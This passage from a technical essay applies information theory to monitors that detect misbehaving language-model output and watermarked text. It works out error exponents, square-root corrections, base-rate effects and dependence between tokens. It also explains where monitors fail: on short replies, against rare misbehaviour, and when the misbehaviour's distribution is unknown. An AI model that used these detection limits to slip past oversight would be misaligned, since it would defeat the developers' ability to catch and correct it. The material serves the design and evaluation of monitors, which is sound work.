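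Because the exponents depend on the square of the gap between the mean scores, a monitor with weak scores needs much more text. Suppose the scores of single sentences follow bell curves of equal width under P and Q, with means half a standard deviation apart. The AUROC for one sentence is then 0.64. With the threshold halfway between the means, both exponents are 0.5²/8 = 0.031 nats per sentence, slightly better than the checker's 0.026. Halving the gap to a quarter of a standard deviation lowers the AUROC only to 0.57, but it cuts the exponents to 0.008, so the monitor needs four times as much text for the same reduction in errors.

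A developer can estimate these exponents without knowing P or Q. Braca and colleagues replace M(t) in Cramér's formula with the average of exp(t × score) over labelled examples, then search for the best t. Rare, extreme scores dominate that average, so a small sample can give a poor estimate. For example, the checker has a 37% chance of marking none of 100 acceptable sentences. The estimated false alarm exponent would then be infinite for any threshold above zero. As one remedy, Braca and colleagues discuss generating artificial data from a tilted distribution, in which the rare scores are common.

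### Watermarks, where independence comes by design

Sentences and tokens in ordinary text are not independent. Watermark detection is unusual because a designer can still make the relevant observations independent. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a language model adds while choosing its words, so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. Here P stands for text without the watermark and Q for text with it. A false alarm attributes a person's writing to the model.

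Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, analysed the Gumbel-max watermark, a method by Scott Aaronson that OpenAI has implemented internally. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens, for example the last five, to produce a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones. If token w has probability p_w and number U_w, the model picks the token with the largest log(U_w)/p_w. Averaged over the random numbers, each token still appears with its original probability, so the watermark doesn't change what the model tends to write.

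The detector looks up each token's number. A person without the key chooses words without regard to these numbers, so the numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call such a quantity a pivotal statistic, because its distribution under P is the same for every text. The detector can therefore set its false alarm rate without a model of human writing. This independence requires fresh numbers at each step. If the numbers depend on the last five tokens, a text that repeats a five-token phrase will repeat the numbers too.

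In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the average number of the chosen token rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If one token is certain, the model picks it whatever its number is, so that step provides no evidence of the watermark.

This makes the miss rate harder to analyse than the false alarm rate. The next-token probabilities change at every step, and the detector usually doesn't know them because it doesn't have the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the exponent for the worst case in a class 𝒞 of next-token distributions. Let h be the function that turns each number Y into a score. With the false alarm rate fixed, the miss rate falls at least as fast as exp(−nR), where

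R = −min over θ ≥ 0 of [θ · E_P h(Y) + max over 𝒞 of log E_Q exp(−θ h(Y))]

E_P is the average over unmarked text, and E_Q is the average over watermarked text. This is Cramér's formula with the threshold set at the average score of unmarked text, as in Stein's lemma, and with the distribution in the class that makes detection hardest. Li and colleagues call R the class-dependent efficiency. If the class contains every possible distribution, R is zero, because the model might give probability 1 to every token it outputs. They therefore limited the probability of the most likely token to at most 1 − Δ, and found the scoring function with the largest R for each Δ.

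The exponent falls sharply as the text becomes more predictable. With two equally likely tokens at every step, the best score gives an exponent of 0.307 nats per token, so eight tokens are enough to cut misses tenfold. If the two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the exponent is 0.029 and the same reduction takes 80 tokens. At 99% and 1%, it takes about 1,200 tokens.

Li and colleagues examined 4,997 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo. In 70% of them, the most likely token had a probability of at most 99%. If only a share γ of the steps belong to the class, the guaranteed exponent is γR. With γ = 0.7, this guarantees a tenfold reduction in error about every 1,700 tokens. The guarantee is pessimistic because it treats the model as 99% sure at all of those steps.

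The choice of score also affects how fast errors shrink. Aaronson's detector adds up −log(1 − Y), which Li and colleagues proved to be less efficient than the best score. With two equally likely tokens at every step, Cramér's formula gives it an exponent of 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the best score, so it needs more than twice as much text. Another common score, log Y, does better than Aaronson's only when Δ is above about 0.18. In the ChatGPT sample, 57% of the distributions were below that threshold.

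Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, considered a detector that sees every pseudorandom number and knows the next-token probabilities. They proved that for any watermark that preserves those probabilities, D(Q‖P) per token equals the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p_w log p_w. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, so a predictable token provides little evidence on average, whichever such watermark is used.

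Practical detectors gather less evidence per token than this limit because they keep only the chosen token's number, a reduction covered by the data-processing inequality. For two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but the chosen token's number carries only 0.19. Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, simplified the detector further to store a running total instead of the whole history. In the same example, its evidence grows by at most 0.09 nats per token. Reaching the 4.6 nats needed for a 1% false alarm rate would take about 7 tokens at the entropy limit, 24 with the best use of the chosen token's number and 49 with the running total. Both papers use e-processes, which let the detector check after every token and are explained in the section on live monitoring.

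Entropy also determines how long a text must be for its watermark to be detected reliably. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* that, for independent tokens with average entropy h, the number of tokens needed grows like (1/h) log(1/h) as h becomes small. Earlier guarantees required a number that grew like 1/h². For h = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the newer result requires about 460 tokens instead of 10,000.

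He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derived a limit that needs no assumption of independence between tokens. They required the false alarm rate to stay at or below α for every possible human author, including one who always writes exactly the same text x. The detector can therefore raise an alarm on x for at most a share α of the possible keys. If the model writes x with probability p(x), the detector catches it with probability at most α, and misses it with probability at least p(x) − α. When the watermark leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, the smallest possible miss rate is

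Σ max{p(x) − α, 0}

with the sum over all complete outputs. Suppose a model gives the same one-line answer to a question 90% of the time, and no other answer has a probability above 1%. With α = 1%, even the best watermark goes undetected in at least 89% of the answers. If every possible output has a probability below α, as is usual for long texts, the limit is zero. He and colleagues prove that schemes reaching the limit exist, but these treat the output as a whole, and a model that writes one token at a time would need an adapted version.

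## What the theory says about short responses

An error exponent describes how fast the error probability shrinks once an output is long, and a ten-sentence reply may be far too short for it to apply. Stein's lemma guarantees only that (1/n) log β approaches −D(P‖Q) as n grows, so β can also include any factor whose logarithm grows more slowly than n. For instance, exp(√n) · exp(−nD) has the same exponent as exp(−nD), but at 100 sentences it is larger by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

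The sentence checker is simple enough that its error rates can be calculated exactly. Suppose the developer wants a false alarm rate below 1% per output. The monitor then raises an alarm at the smallest number of marks that a well-behaved source reaches less than 1% of the time. The last column of the table gives the miss rate estimated from the exponent alone, with D = D(P‖Q) = 0.071.

| Sentences | Marks needed | False alarm rate | Power | True miss rate | exp(−nD) |
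|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.43% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.33% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.34% | 97.6% | 0.024 | 0.0008 |

With ten sentences, the best monitor misses about three in four misbehaving outputs, while the estimate from the exponent is only half. The true miss rate is 1.5 times the estimate at 10 sentences, 3.5 times at 30 and 30 times at 100, so over this range the estimate gets worse as the text gets longer.

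Rounding explains little of this gap. Marks come in whole numbers, so at 100 sentences the false alarm rate falls from 1.8% with a threshold of four marks to 0.34% with a threshold of five. A monitor could reach exactly 1% by raising an alarm on every output with five or more marks and on 44% of those with exactly four, but it would still miss 1.7% of misbehaving outputs, about 20 times the suggested figure.

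### The square-root correction

A better approximation adds two terms:

log β ≈ −nD + z√(nV) − ½ log n

V is the variance of one sentence's log-likelihood ratio under P:

V = Σ P(x) · [log(P(x)/Q(x)) − D]²

The number z is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α. It is 1.64 for a false alarm rate of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) traces the formula to Volker Strassen. Others later questioned the rigour of his proof, and Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú proved a stronger version.

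The proof in *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) shows where the terms come from. For a well-behaved source, the total evidence for good behaviour in an output of n sentences averages nD, with a standard deviation of √(nV). To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only the 1% of good outputs with the lowest totals, so its threshold must be about nD − z√(nV). As in the proof of Stein's lemma, the miss rate is then at most about exp(−nD + z√(nV)). The last term, −½ log n, appears because most good outputs have totals well above the threshold, so their probability under Q is lower than this bound assumes.

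For the checker, V = 0.057. At 100 sentences, the three terms are −7.13, +5.55 and −2.30, which add up to −3.89 and give a miss rate of about 0.021, compared with a true rate of 0.024. At 30 sentences, the formula gives 0.45 and the true rate is 0.41. At 10 sentences, the formula gives 0.90 and the true rate is 0.74.

The square-root term, which allows for unlucky good outputs, matters most in short text because it grows only like √n, while the evidence, nD, grows in proportion to n. The two are equal when n = z²V/D², which for the checker is about 61 sentences. Below that length, the allowance is larger than nD. It still cancels 78% of nD at 100 sentences, but only about 25% at 1,000 and 8% at 10,000.

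The false alarm limit therefore matters more than one would expect from the exponent. At 100 sentences, tightening the limit from 5% to 0.1% leaves the exponent unchanged but raises the number of marks needed from four to six and the miss rate from 0.8% to 5.8%.

Strassen's formula can fail when the limit on false alarms is very strict. Lungu and Kontoyiannis tested it on 50 observations of an event with probability 60% under P and 25% under Q. With false alarms limited to 6 in 100,000, the smallest possible miss rate is 9.8%. The exponent alone gives about one in a million, and Strassen's formula gives 84, although a probability cannot exceed 1. For such strict limits, they recommend writing the false alarm limit as exp(−nδ), taking the best miss exponent for that δ from Hoeffding's trade-off, and adding a logarithmic correction. This method gives 8.3%. For the checker at 100 sentences,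 it gives 0.9%, which is further from the true miss rate than the result from Strassen's formula.

They also prove an upper bound on the miss rate with explicit constants, but it holds only for n above a minimum that depends on α and on how lopsided the evidence is. For the checker with a 1% limit, the minimum is about 240,000 sentences. Below that, the formula's accuracy needs checking, and for short outputs an exact calculation or a simulation is safer.

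### When misbehaviour is rare

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model monitors, scores them by miss rate and false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, or prior probability, of misbehaviour, so it can't be calculated from these two rates alone.

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and the monitor checks a million outputs of 100 sentences each. It catches about 98 of the 100 bad outputs but also raises about 3,430 false alarms, so only 2.8% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 1.7% for outputs of 30 sentences and 0.6% for outputs of ten.

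A base rate of this order is plausible for some deployments. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, among tens of millions of records of OpenAI's internal coding agents at work. At most about one record in 10,000 therefore raised such an alert, so the monitor's false alarm rate at that severity was no higher. Actual misbehaviour may be more common than the alerts, because OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses it in real traffic, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand.

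Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in computer security. In his example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With the same false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of them is still right in 58% of its alarms, because the false alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson expected that a security officer who faced mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

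A monitor's alarms are more reliable if it requires more marks before raising one, but in short outputs it then misses most misbehaviour. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the checker's monitor must require at least five marks in 10 sentences, five in 30 or seven in 100 for most of its alarms to be right. At these thresholds it catches 0.2%, 18% and 88% of misbehaviour respectively.

Moving from odds of one in 10,000 to even odds takes about 9.2 nats of evidence, the natural log of 10,000. Gathering that much takes about 64 sentences of misbehaviour on average, twice as many as when the base rate is one in a hundred.

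Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, proved that a calculation of this kind gives the right order of magnitude. Let π be the base rate of misbehaviour. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an average error of π, so suppose the developer wants an error somewhat below that. Up to a constant factor, the number of observations needed is π log(1/π) divided by the mutual information between the truth and one observation. When misbehaviour is rare, this information is about π · D(Q‖P), so the ratio is close to log(1/π)/D(Q‖P), which is again about 64 sentences.

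The usual estimate from the exponent ignores the base rate, π. Pensia and colleagues show that the estimate becomes accurate only when the target average error is below π². For a base rate of one in 10,000, π² is one in 100 million.

The problem is milder when misbehaviour is more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, and assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of malicious requests among user queries. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the models tested achieved the balance that the benchmark requires for deployment. A monitor that just met both conditions at that base rate would have a false alarm rate of 2.8%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, only about 0.3% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

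Whether an alarm that is usually false is still useful depends on the action it triggers. If the benefit of acting on a true alarm is b and the loss from acting on a false one is c, acting is worthwhile when the share of alarms that are true exceeds c/(b + c). When only 2.8% of alarms are true, c must be less than about 1/35 of b. That may hold if an alarm triggers a second automated check, but it is unlikely to hold if an alarm leads to the suspension of a customer's account.

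*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculated this break-even point for monitors that flag a step in a model's reasoning so that the model reconsiders it. In one version of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms disrupted 13.0% of sound steps, and at least 56.0% of alarms had to be right for accuracy to improve. In another version, the figures were 22.8% and 58.9%. In the most favourable case, more than 70% of the alarms could be wrong and the monitor would still help.

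A yes-or-no alarm also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. An output of 100 sentences with five marks is only 12 times as probable under Q as under P. One with ten marks, the average for a misbehaving source, is almost two million times as probable. Even at a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds that such a source is misbehaving are nearly 190 to 1. A monitor that reports its score therefore lets reviewers start with the cases most likely to be real misbehaviour.

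### When the monitor does not know Q

The analysis so far requires knowing how a misbehaving source behaves. But a developer usually has many examples of acceptable output and can't list every way the output could go wrong. Statisticians call a hypothesis composite if it covers a family of distributions, and a test universal if it has to work against any Q that differs from P.

If the developer knows that misbehaviour raises the marking rate above 1%, but not by how much, counting marks is still the best test, and the false alarm limit alone sets the threshold. The test's power still depends on the true rate. With a threshold of five marks in 100 sentences, the monitor catches 97.6% of sources with a marking rate of 10% but only 18% of those with a rate of 3%. With 1,000 sentences and a threshold of 19 marks, it catches about 99% of sources with a 3% rate.

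Detection is harder when misbehaviour could change the text in any direction. Suppose the checker sorts each sentence into one of k categories, and the monitor knows how often each category occurs in acceptable text. Hoeffding's test calculates the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the expected ones and raises an alarm if it is too large. This divergence, multiplied by the number of sentences n, is the log-likelihood ratio for whichever Q fits the text best. Because this Q is fitted to the text itself, it also fits the random variation, so the divergence is usually above zero even for acceptable text.

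*Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009) measured this effect. For long acceptable texts, the score's mean and variance are both about ½(k − 1), where k is the number of categories and the score is in nats. With 1,000 categories, acceptable text therefore produces about 500 nats of apparent evidence on average, with a standard deviation of 22. The monitor can raise its threshold by 500 to allow for the average, but it can't remove the variation, so real evidence has to be large enough to stand out against it.

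Hoeffding's test nevertheless has the same exponent, D(P‖Q), as the best test for a known Q. It can still need much more text, because its square-root term is larger. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024) showed in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests* that z is replaced in this term by the square root of the value that a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. For a 1% false alarm rate, z is 2.33, while its replacement is 4.65 with ten categories and 11.6 with 100. If D and V keep the checker's values, the length at which the square-root term equals nD rises from 61 sentences to about 240 with ten categories and 1,500 with 100.

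Partial knowledge of Q reduces the test's variance. Unnikrishnan and colleagues limit the test to d features chosen in advance, such as the frequencies of a few groups of words, so the variance grows with d instead of k. With 20 groups in place of 1,000 categories, the standard deviation falls from 22 nats to about 3. The exponent stays the same if the true Q belongs to the family that these features describe. But the test would miss misbehaviour that leaves all the chosen features unchanged. Harsha and colleagues found that the test does better against some kinds of Q when another measure of distance replaces KL divergence.

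Not knowing how a source misbehaves delays detection most when the vocabulary is larger than the text is long, which is normal for single tokens. Suppose a well-behaved source P picks words evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, while a misbehaving source Q picks evenly from only half of them. A monitor that knows which half can decide almost at once, because P has less than a one in 1,000 chance of staying within it for ten words. Without that knowledge, a monitor can only count repetitions, which are twice as common under Q. In 100 words, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.1 under P and 0.2 under Q, a difference that is nearly useless for detection. In 1,000 words, the expected numbers are 10 and 20.

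Huang and Meyn (2012), in *Generalized Error Exponents For Small Sample Universal Hypothesis Testing*, analysed the general problem when P is spread evenly over a vocabulary of size m. When the response length n is much smaller than m but much larger than √m, the best achievable error falls like exp(−J · n²/m) for some constant J, so doubling the length quadruples the exponent. When n is only of the order of √m, about 220 words here, no test can drive both error rates to zero. Counting the words that appear exactly once achieves the best J, while the better-known chi-square test does not. These numbers do not carry over directly to real text, which uses common words far more than rare ones, but a monitor that compares raw word frequencies in a short reply also has few repetitions to work with.

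Often P is not known exactly either, and the monitor has only samples of good and bad text. Gutman's test, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended in *Large and Small Deviations for Statistical Sequence Matching*, compares the new text with each sample and can return no decision. Zhou and colleagues explain that if the test always had to choose, its worst-case error rate could be close to one, because two unknown sources may be almost identical. When the test returns no decision on a short reply, the monitor could pass the reply to a person or wait for more text.

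### One decisive sentence

Misbehaviour is hard to detect in a short response when each sentence provides only weak evidence. But a single sentence can be enough if it is common enough under Q and practically impossible under P, as with most of the policy violations described earlier.

Suppose a better checker never marks an acceptable sentence and still marks 10% of a misbehaving source's sentences. Under P every sentence contributes the same amount to the score, so V is zero and the square-root term disappears. The monitor raises an alarm at the first mark and never raises a false one. It misses a misbehaving source only if none of the n sentences has a mark. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ, which equals exp(−nD) exactly at every length. The miss rate is 35% for ten sentences and 4% for 30, compared with 74% and 41% for the original checker.

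The base rate also matters much less here. With the better checker, 22 sentences are enough to catch 90% of misbehaving sources without any false alarms, whether one output in ten misbehaves or one in 10,000. Pensia and colleagues use a similar example to show that the amount of text needed can depend on which of the two hypotheses is the rare one.

In the reverse case, the sign of misbehaviour is that something is missing. For example, a well-behaved model might express doubt in 10% of its sentences and a misbehaving one never. No single sentence can then prove misbehaviour, so the monitor has to wait until the absence of doubt is convincing. If one output in 10,000 misbehaves, the monitor needs 110 sentences to reduce the average error to a tenth of the base rate, the same target as in the previous case.

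A mark is decisive evidence only if the checker almost never marks acceptable text. If the better checker wrongly marked one acceptable sentence in 100,000, a mark would multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 10,000. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a mark on a one-sentence reply would then raise the odds only to even.

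## What changes when each token depends on those before it

Unlike the checker's marks, a model's tokens depend on one another. After "The patient's temperature was", a number is nearly certain, and a reply that opens with a false claim often builds on it. The monitor's chance of error can still shrink exponentially as the text grows, but only if the monitor judges each token against the text before it and new evidence keeps arriving.

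### Separating evidence from luck

The log-likelihood ratio of an autoregressive text is still a sum with one term per token:

ℓₜ = log [Q(xₜ | earlier tokens) / P(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

Suppose Q is true, and take the text written so far as given. The average of the next term over all possible next tokens is

dₜ = D(Q(· | earlier tokens) ‖ P(· | earlier tokens))

The quantity dₜ is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that step, so it is never negative. If both distributions are certain of the same next token, dₜ is zero. If Q gives "safe" a probability of 60% and "unsafe" 40%, while P gives each 50%, dₜ is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats.

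The actual term differs from this average because the choice of token is random. The difference, ℓₜ − dₜ, has an average of zero whatever the earlier text was. The sum of these differences is a martingale, which is a running total whose expected next change is always zero, given everything so far. A gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets are the usual example. The gambler may set each stake after looking at earlier results, so the bets are not independent, but no bet has an expected profit. The total score is therefore

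ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ = (d₁ + … + dₙ) + martingale

The proof of Cramér's bound uses independence only once, to write the mean of exp(t × sum) as a product of n equal factors. For a martingale, we can instead average over the last token first, holding the earlier text fixed. This gives a factor with an upper limit that holds for every possible earlier text. Repeating this for each earlier token, back to the first, bounds the whole mean by the product of these limits.

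The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is the best-known result of this argument. If each step of the martingale can vary only within a range of width w, then for any s > 0

probability that the martingale is at or below −s ≤ exp(−2s²/(nw²))

Suppose the dₜ add up to at least nd, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches nd/2. The monitor then misses only if the martingale falls below −nd/2, so the miss rate is at most exp(−nd²/(2w²)). This bound falls exponentially with length and doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

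False alarms are easier to control. When text is drawn from P, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) averages at most 1, so the probability that it reaches exp(c) is at most exp(−c). A threshold of 4.6 nats on the log of this ratio therefore keeps the false alarm rate to about 1% or less, at any length and under any kind of dependence.

### The price of a guarantee

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can require a lot of text to guarantee a low miss rate. Suppose d is 0.02 nats per token, as in the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". Real text also contains tokens on which P and Q disagree more, so suppose each log-ratio can lie between −2 and 2. A token's probabilities under P and Q then differ by a factor of at most 7.4, and w is 4. With the threshold at half the expected evidence, the inequality guarantees a miss rate below 1% only after about 368,000 tokens, the length of several novels.

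The bound is so weak because it allows for text in which every term swings across the whole range. In the "safe" or "unsafe" example, the terms are 0.18 and −0.22, and their variance is only 0.04. Bounds that use the variance need much less text. Chebyshev's inequality uses nothing else. Freedman's inequality combines the variance V with the largest possible downward step b, about 2 here:

probability that the martingale is at or below −s ≤ exp(−s²/(2(nV + bs/3)))

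A normal approximation treats the martingale as a bell curve with variance nV. It gives a realistic estimate but no guarantee.

| Method | Tokens for 1% misses, threshold at half the expected evidence | Tokens for 1% misses, threshold fixed at 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | 368,000 | 93,000 |
| Chebyshev | 40,000 | 10,500 |
| Freedman | 4,300 | 1,600 |
| Normal approximation | 2,200 | 950 |

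The first threshold rises with the length of the text, reaching 43 nats at 4,300 tokens, so it is far stricter on false alarms than a 1% limit requires. With a threshold of zero, the normal approximation gives a 1% miss rate at about 540 tokens. In the "safe" or "unsafe" example, the false alarm rate would also be about 1%, but the general bound on that rate, exp(−c), equals 1 when c is zero and so doesn't limit it.

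### What the monitor has to know

To compute each term, the monitor needs the probabilities that P and Q assign to the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. If P and Q are models the monitor can run, it passes the text through both and subtracts the log-probabilities. For misbehaviour, Q is usually a guess, such as a copy of the model that a developer has trained to misbehave.

If the monitor knows P exactly but has only an estimate Q̂ of Q, the score may stop rising on misbehaving text, as it did for the monitor tuned to the wrong marking rate. If the score would rise by only 0.02 nats per token with the true Q, it stops rising when Q̂ gives the actual tokens about 2% too little probability on average. The limit on false alarms still holds, because the average of Q̂(x)/P(x) under P is at most 1 for any Q̂.

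A mistake about P is more dangerous because it removes that limit. For example, when the checker copies its verdict on the opening sentence onto all the others, a monitor that treats the copies as independent adds 2.3 nats for each mark, so ten marked sentences score 23 nats. The correct total is 2.3, because after the first mark the other nine are certain under both P and Q.

Even with the right probabilities, the dₜ may shrink as the text continues, or they may all reflect one hidden cause. The next section covers both cases.

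### Error exponents for dependent text

Stein's lemma also extends to dependent observations. *High-Rate Quantization for the Neyman-Pearson Detection of Hidden Markov Processes*, by Villard, Bianchi and colleagues (2010), states this version and credits it to Chen. If the average score per token in favour of P converges to a positive constant K when P is true, then the miss rate falls like exp(−nK) for every fixed false alarm rate. The earlier proof still works because it used independence only to show that the average converges. In the cases below, K is the divergence rate, which is the limit of the KL divergence per token as the text grows longer.

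The divergence rate has a simple formula for Markov sources, in which each token depends only on the one before it:

divergence rate = Σ π(a) · D(P(· | a) ‖ Q(· | a))

Here π(a) is the long-run share of token a under P. A language model with a fixed context window is also a Markov source if its state is taken to be the contents of the whole window. There are far too many possible windows to compute the sum, but a developer can estimate the rate by generating long texts from P and averaging the log-ratio per token.

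In a hidden Markov source, each observation depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. No fixed number of past observations fully identifies that state, so the rate is the average difference between log P and log Q for the next observation given the entire past. Villard and colleagues ensure that this average exists by requiring that any hidden state can follow any other, with a probability density between fixed positive limits. The influence of past observations on the next prediction then decays exponentially with distance. A language model need not satisfy such a condition, since it may repeat a name from its first line a thousand tokens later.

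Han (2000), in *Hypothesis Testing with the General Source*, proved a formula that needs no such condition, and no assumption that the source behaves the same way throughout. Let R be a possible value of the average score per token in favour of P. Let η(R) be the exponent at which the probability of a score of R or lower vanishes under P. If the false alarm rate has to fall at least as fast as exp(−nr), the best possible miss exponent is

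the smallest value of R + η(R) among all R with η(R) < r

We can group the outputs by their score. Under P, the outputs with a score near R have a total probability of about exp(−n · η(R)). Each is less probable under Q by a factor of exp(nR), so their total probability under Q is about exp(−n[R + η(R)]). If η(R) is below r, raising an alarm on the whole group would cause too many false alarms, so the monitor has to let nearly all of it pass. Among the groups it has to let pass, the one with the highest probability under Q determines the miss rate. The miss rate therefore shrinks with an exponent equal to the smallest value of R + η(R) for which η(R) is below r (strictly, the greatest lower bound of these values).

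For independent tokens, the formula reduces to Hoeffding's trade-off. Han also derives a version for Markov sources, which uses transition probabilities in place of single-token probabilities. The formula still applies when acceptable text comes from one of two sources, chosen once at the start. In that case, the exponent approaches the smaller of the two sources' divergences from Q as r approaches zero.

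### Perplexity and the error exponent

For detecting machine-written text, the exponent is closely related to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Varshney, Keskar and Socher derived the relation in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), with human writing as P and the model's text as Q.

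The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, the average of −log Q per token of human text. It equals the entropy of human language, H(P), plus D(P‖Q). With the false alarm rate fixed, the exponent for missing machine text is therefore

D(P‖Q) = log(perplexity) − H(P)

H(P) is hard to measure, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels when models are compared. If a new model lowers the perplexity from 20 to 15, the exponent falls by log(20/15), or 0.29 nats per token. If the best achievable perplexity were 12, the exponent would fall from 0.51 to 0.22, and a tenfold reduction in misses would take about ten tokens instead of four or five. Better language models are therefore harder to detect. The same holds for misbehaviour in general, where misses become rare quickly if the misbehaving model is bad at predicting acceptable text.

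Varshney and colleagues also conjectured an upper limit on the exponent for models that learn from a given amount of text. The conjecture relies on an unproved inequality between the total KL divergence of two texts and a distance that can never exceed 1. The total divergence usually grows in proportion to length, so the inequality as written can't hold with a fixed constant, though a version that uses the divergence per token might.

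### Does independence make detection easier?

Varshney and colleagues first present their formula for independent tokens. They argue that this assumption "only makes the hypothesis test easier" than for realistic text, so its results act as a bound. Their argument holds in some cases, such as the checker that copies its first verdict, but not in general.

Suppose a checker labels each sentence as confident or hedged. With an acceptable source, each label is a fair coin flip. With a misbehaving source, the first label is a coin flip, and each later label differs from the one before it with a probability of only 10%. Half of the labels are "confident" on average under both P and Q, so a monitor that treats them as independent finds no divergence at all. But the formula for Markov sources gives

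0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats per label

This is about seven times the exponent of the original sentence checker. If the coin flips were the misbehaviour and the chain were acceptable, the rate would be 0.37.

All of the evidence is in how often the label changes. Over twenty sentences the label can change 19 times, and on average it changes 9.5 times under P and 1.9 times under Q. A monitor that raises an alarm at four or fewer changes has a false alarm rate of 1.0% and a miss rate of 3.5%. A monitor that only counts the "confident" labels does worse, because the count averages ten under both P and Q and differs only in its spread, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 under P and 5.9 under Q. Longer texts barely help this monitor, because the ratio between the two standard deviations levels off at 3.

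If acceptable observations are independent and the frequencies of single misbehaving observations stay the same, dependence among the misbehaving observations can only increase D(Q‖P), the average evidence from a misbehaving source. But when the false alarm rate is fixed, the miss exponent depends on D(P‖Q), which this dependence may raise or lower.

In *Neyman-Pearson Detection of Gauss-Markov Signals in Noise*, Sung, Tong and Poor found that correlation can either lower or raise the exponent. Under P, the observations are independent random noise. Under Q, they also contain a random signal, each value of which has correlation *a* with the previous one. If the signal's variance is at least as large as the noise's, more correlation always lowers the exponent. If the signal is weaker than the noise, some correlation gives a higher exponent than none.

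By their formula, raising a from 0 to 0.8 increases the exponent from 0.012 to 0.020 nats per observation for a signal with a quarter of the noise's variance, but lowers it from 0.74 to 0.46 for a signal with ten times the noise's variance. Correlation makes a weak signal easier to find because the detector can average out the noise over neighbouring observations. A strong signal is already visible, so new values are more useful than similar ones. At a = 1, the signal is a single random value repeated throughout, and Sung and colleagues show that the miss rate falls only as 1/√n.

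### Checking a text against a single model

A monitor without a model of Q can still check whether a text looks like the output of P. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves an equipartition property that allows this even when each token depends on earlier ones. A text's log-perplexity is the average of −log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) over its tokens. If P generated the text, then as the text grows, this average approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions P used to generate it.

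Given the earlier text, the average of −log P for the next token is the entropy at that step, so the running sum of the differences between the two is a martingale. The martingale proof assumes that every token the model might write has a probability above some small minimum, such as one in ten billion. Mudireddy and colleagues also bound the deviations informally with Chebyshev's inequality, treating the tokens as independent draws from the model's next-token distributions along that text. The Chebyshev bound doesn't need this independence assumption, because the variance of a martingale is the sum of the average variances of its steps.

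Passing this check doesn't prove that P wrote the text. In the label example, every sequence of n labels has probability 1/2ⁿ under P, so its log-perplexity is log 2, equal to the entropy, whichever source produced it. The misbehaving source therefore passes at any length, even though the likelihood ratio gains 0.37 nats of evidence against it per label.

Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*, built a test on the same comparison, which attributes a text to a known model if the text's log-perplexity is close enough to the average entropy. They proved that both error rates fall exponentially if the other source's average divergence from the model exceeds the model's own entropy by some margin. This is a strong condition, and the example of the labels doesn't meet it, because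 the entropy is 0.69 nats and the divergence is 0.37. They point out that a weaker condition is enough, a gap between the model's entropy and its cross-entropy on the other source's text, but there is no gap in that example.

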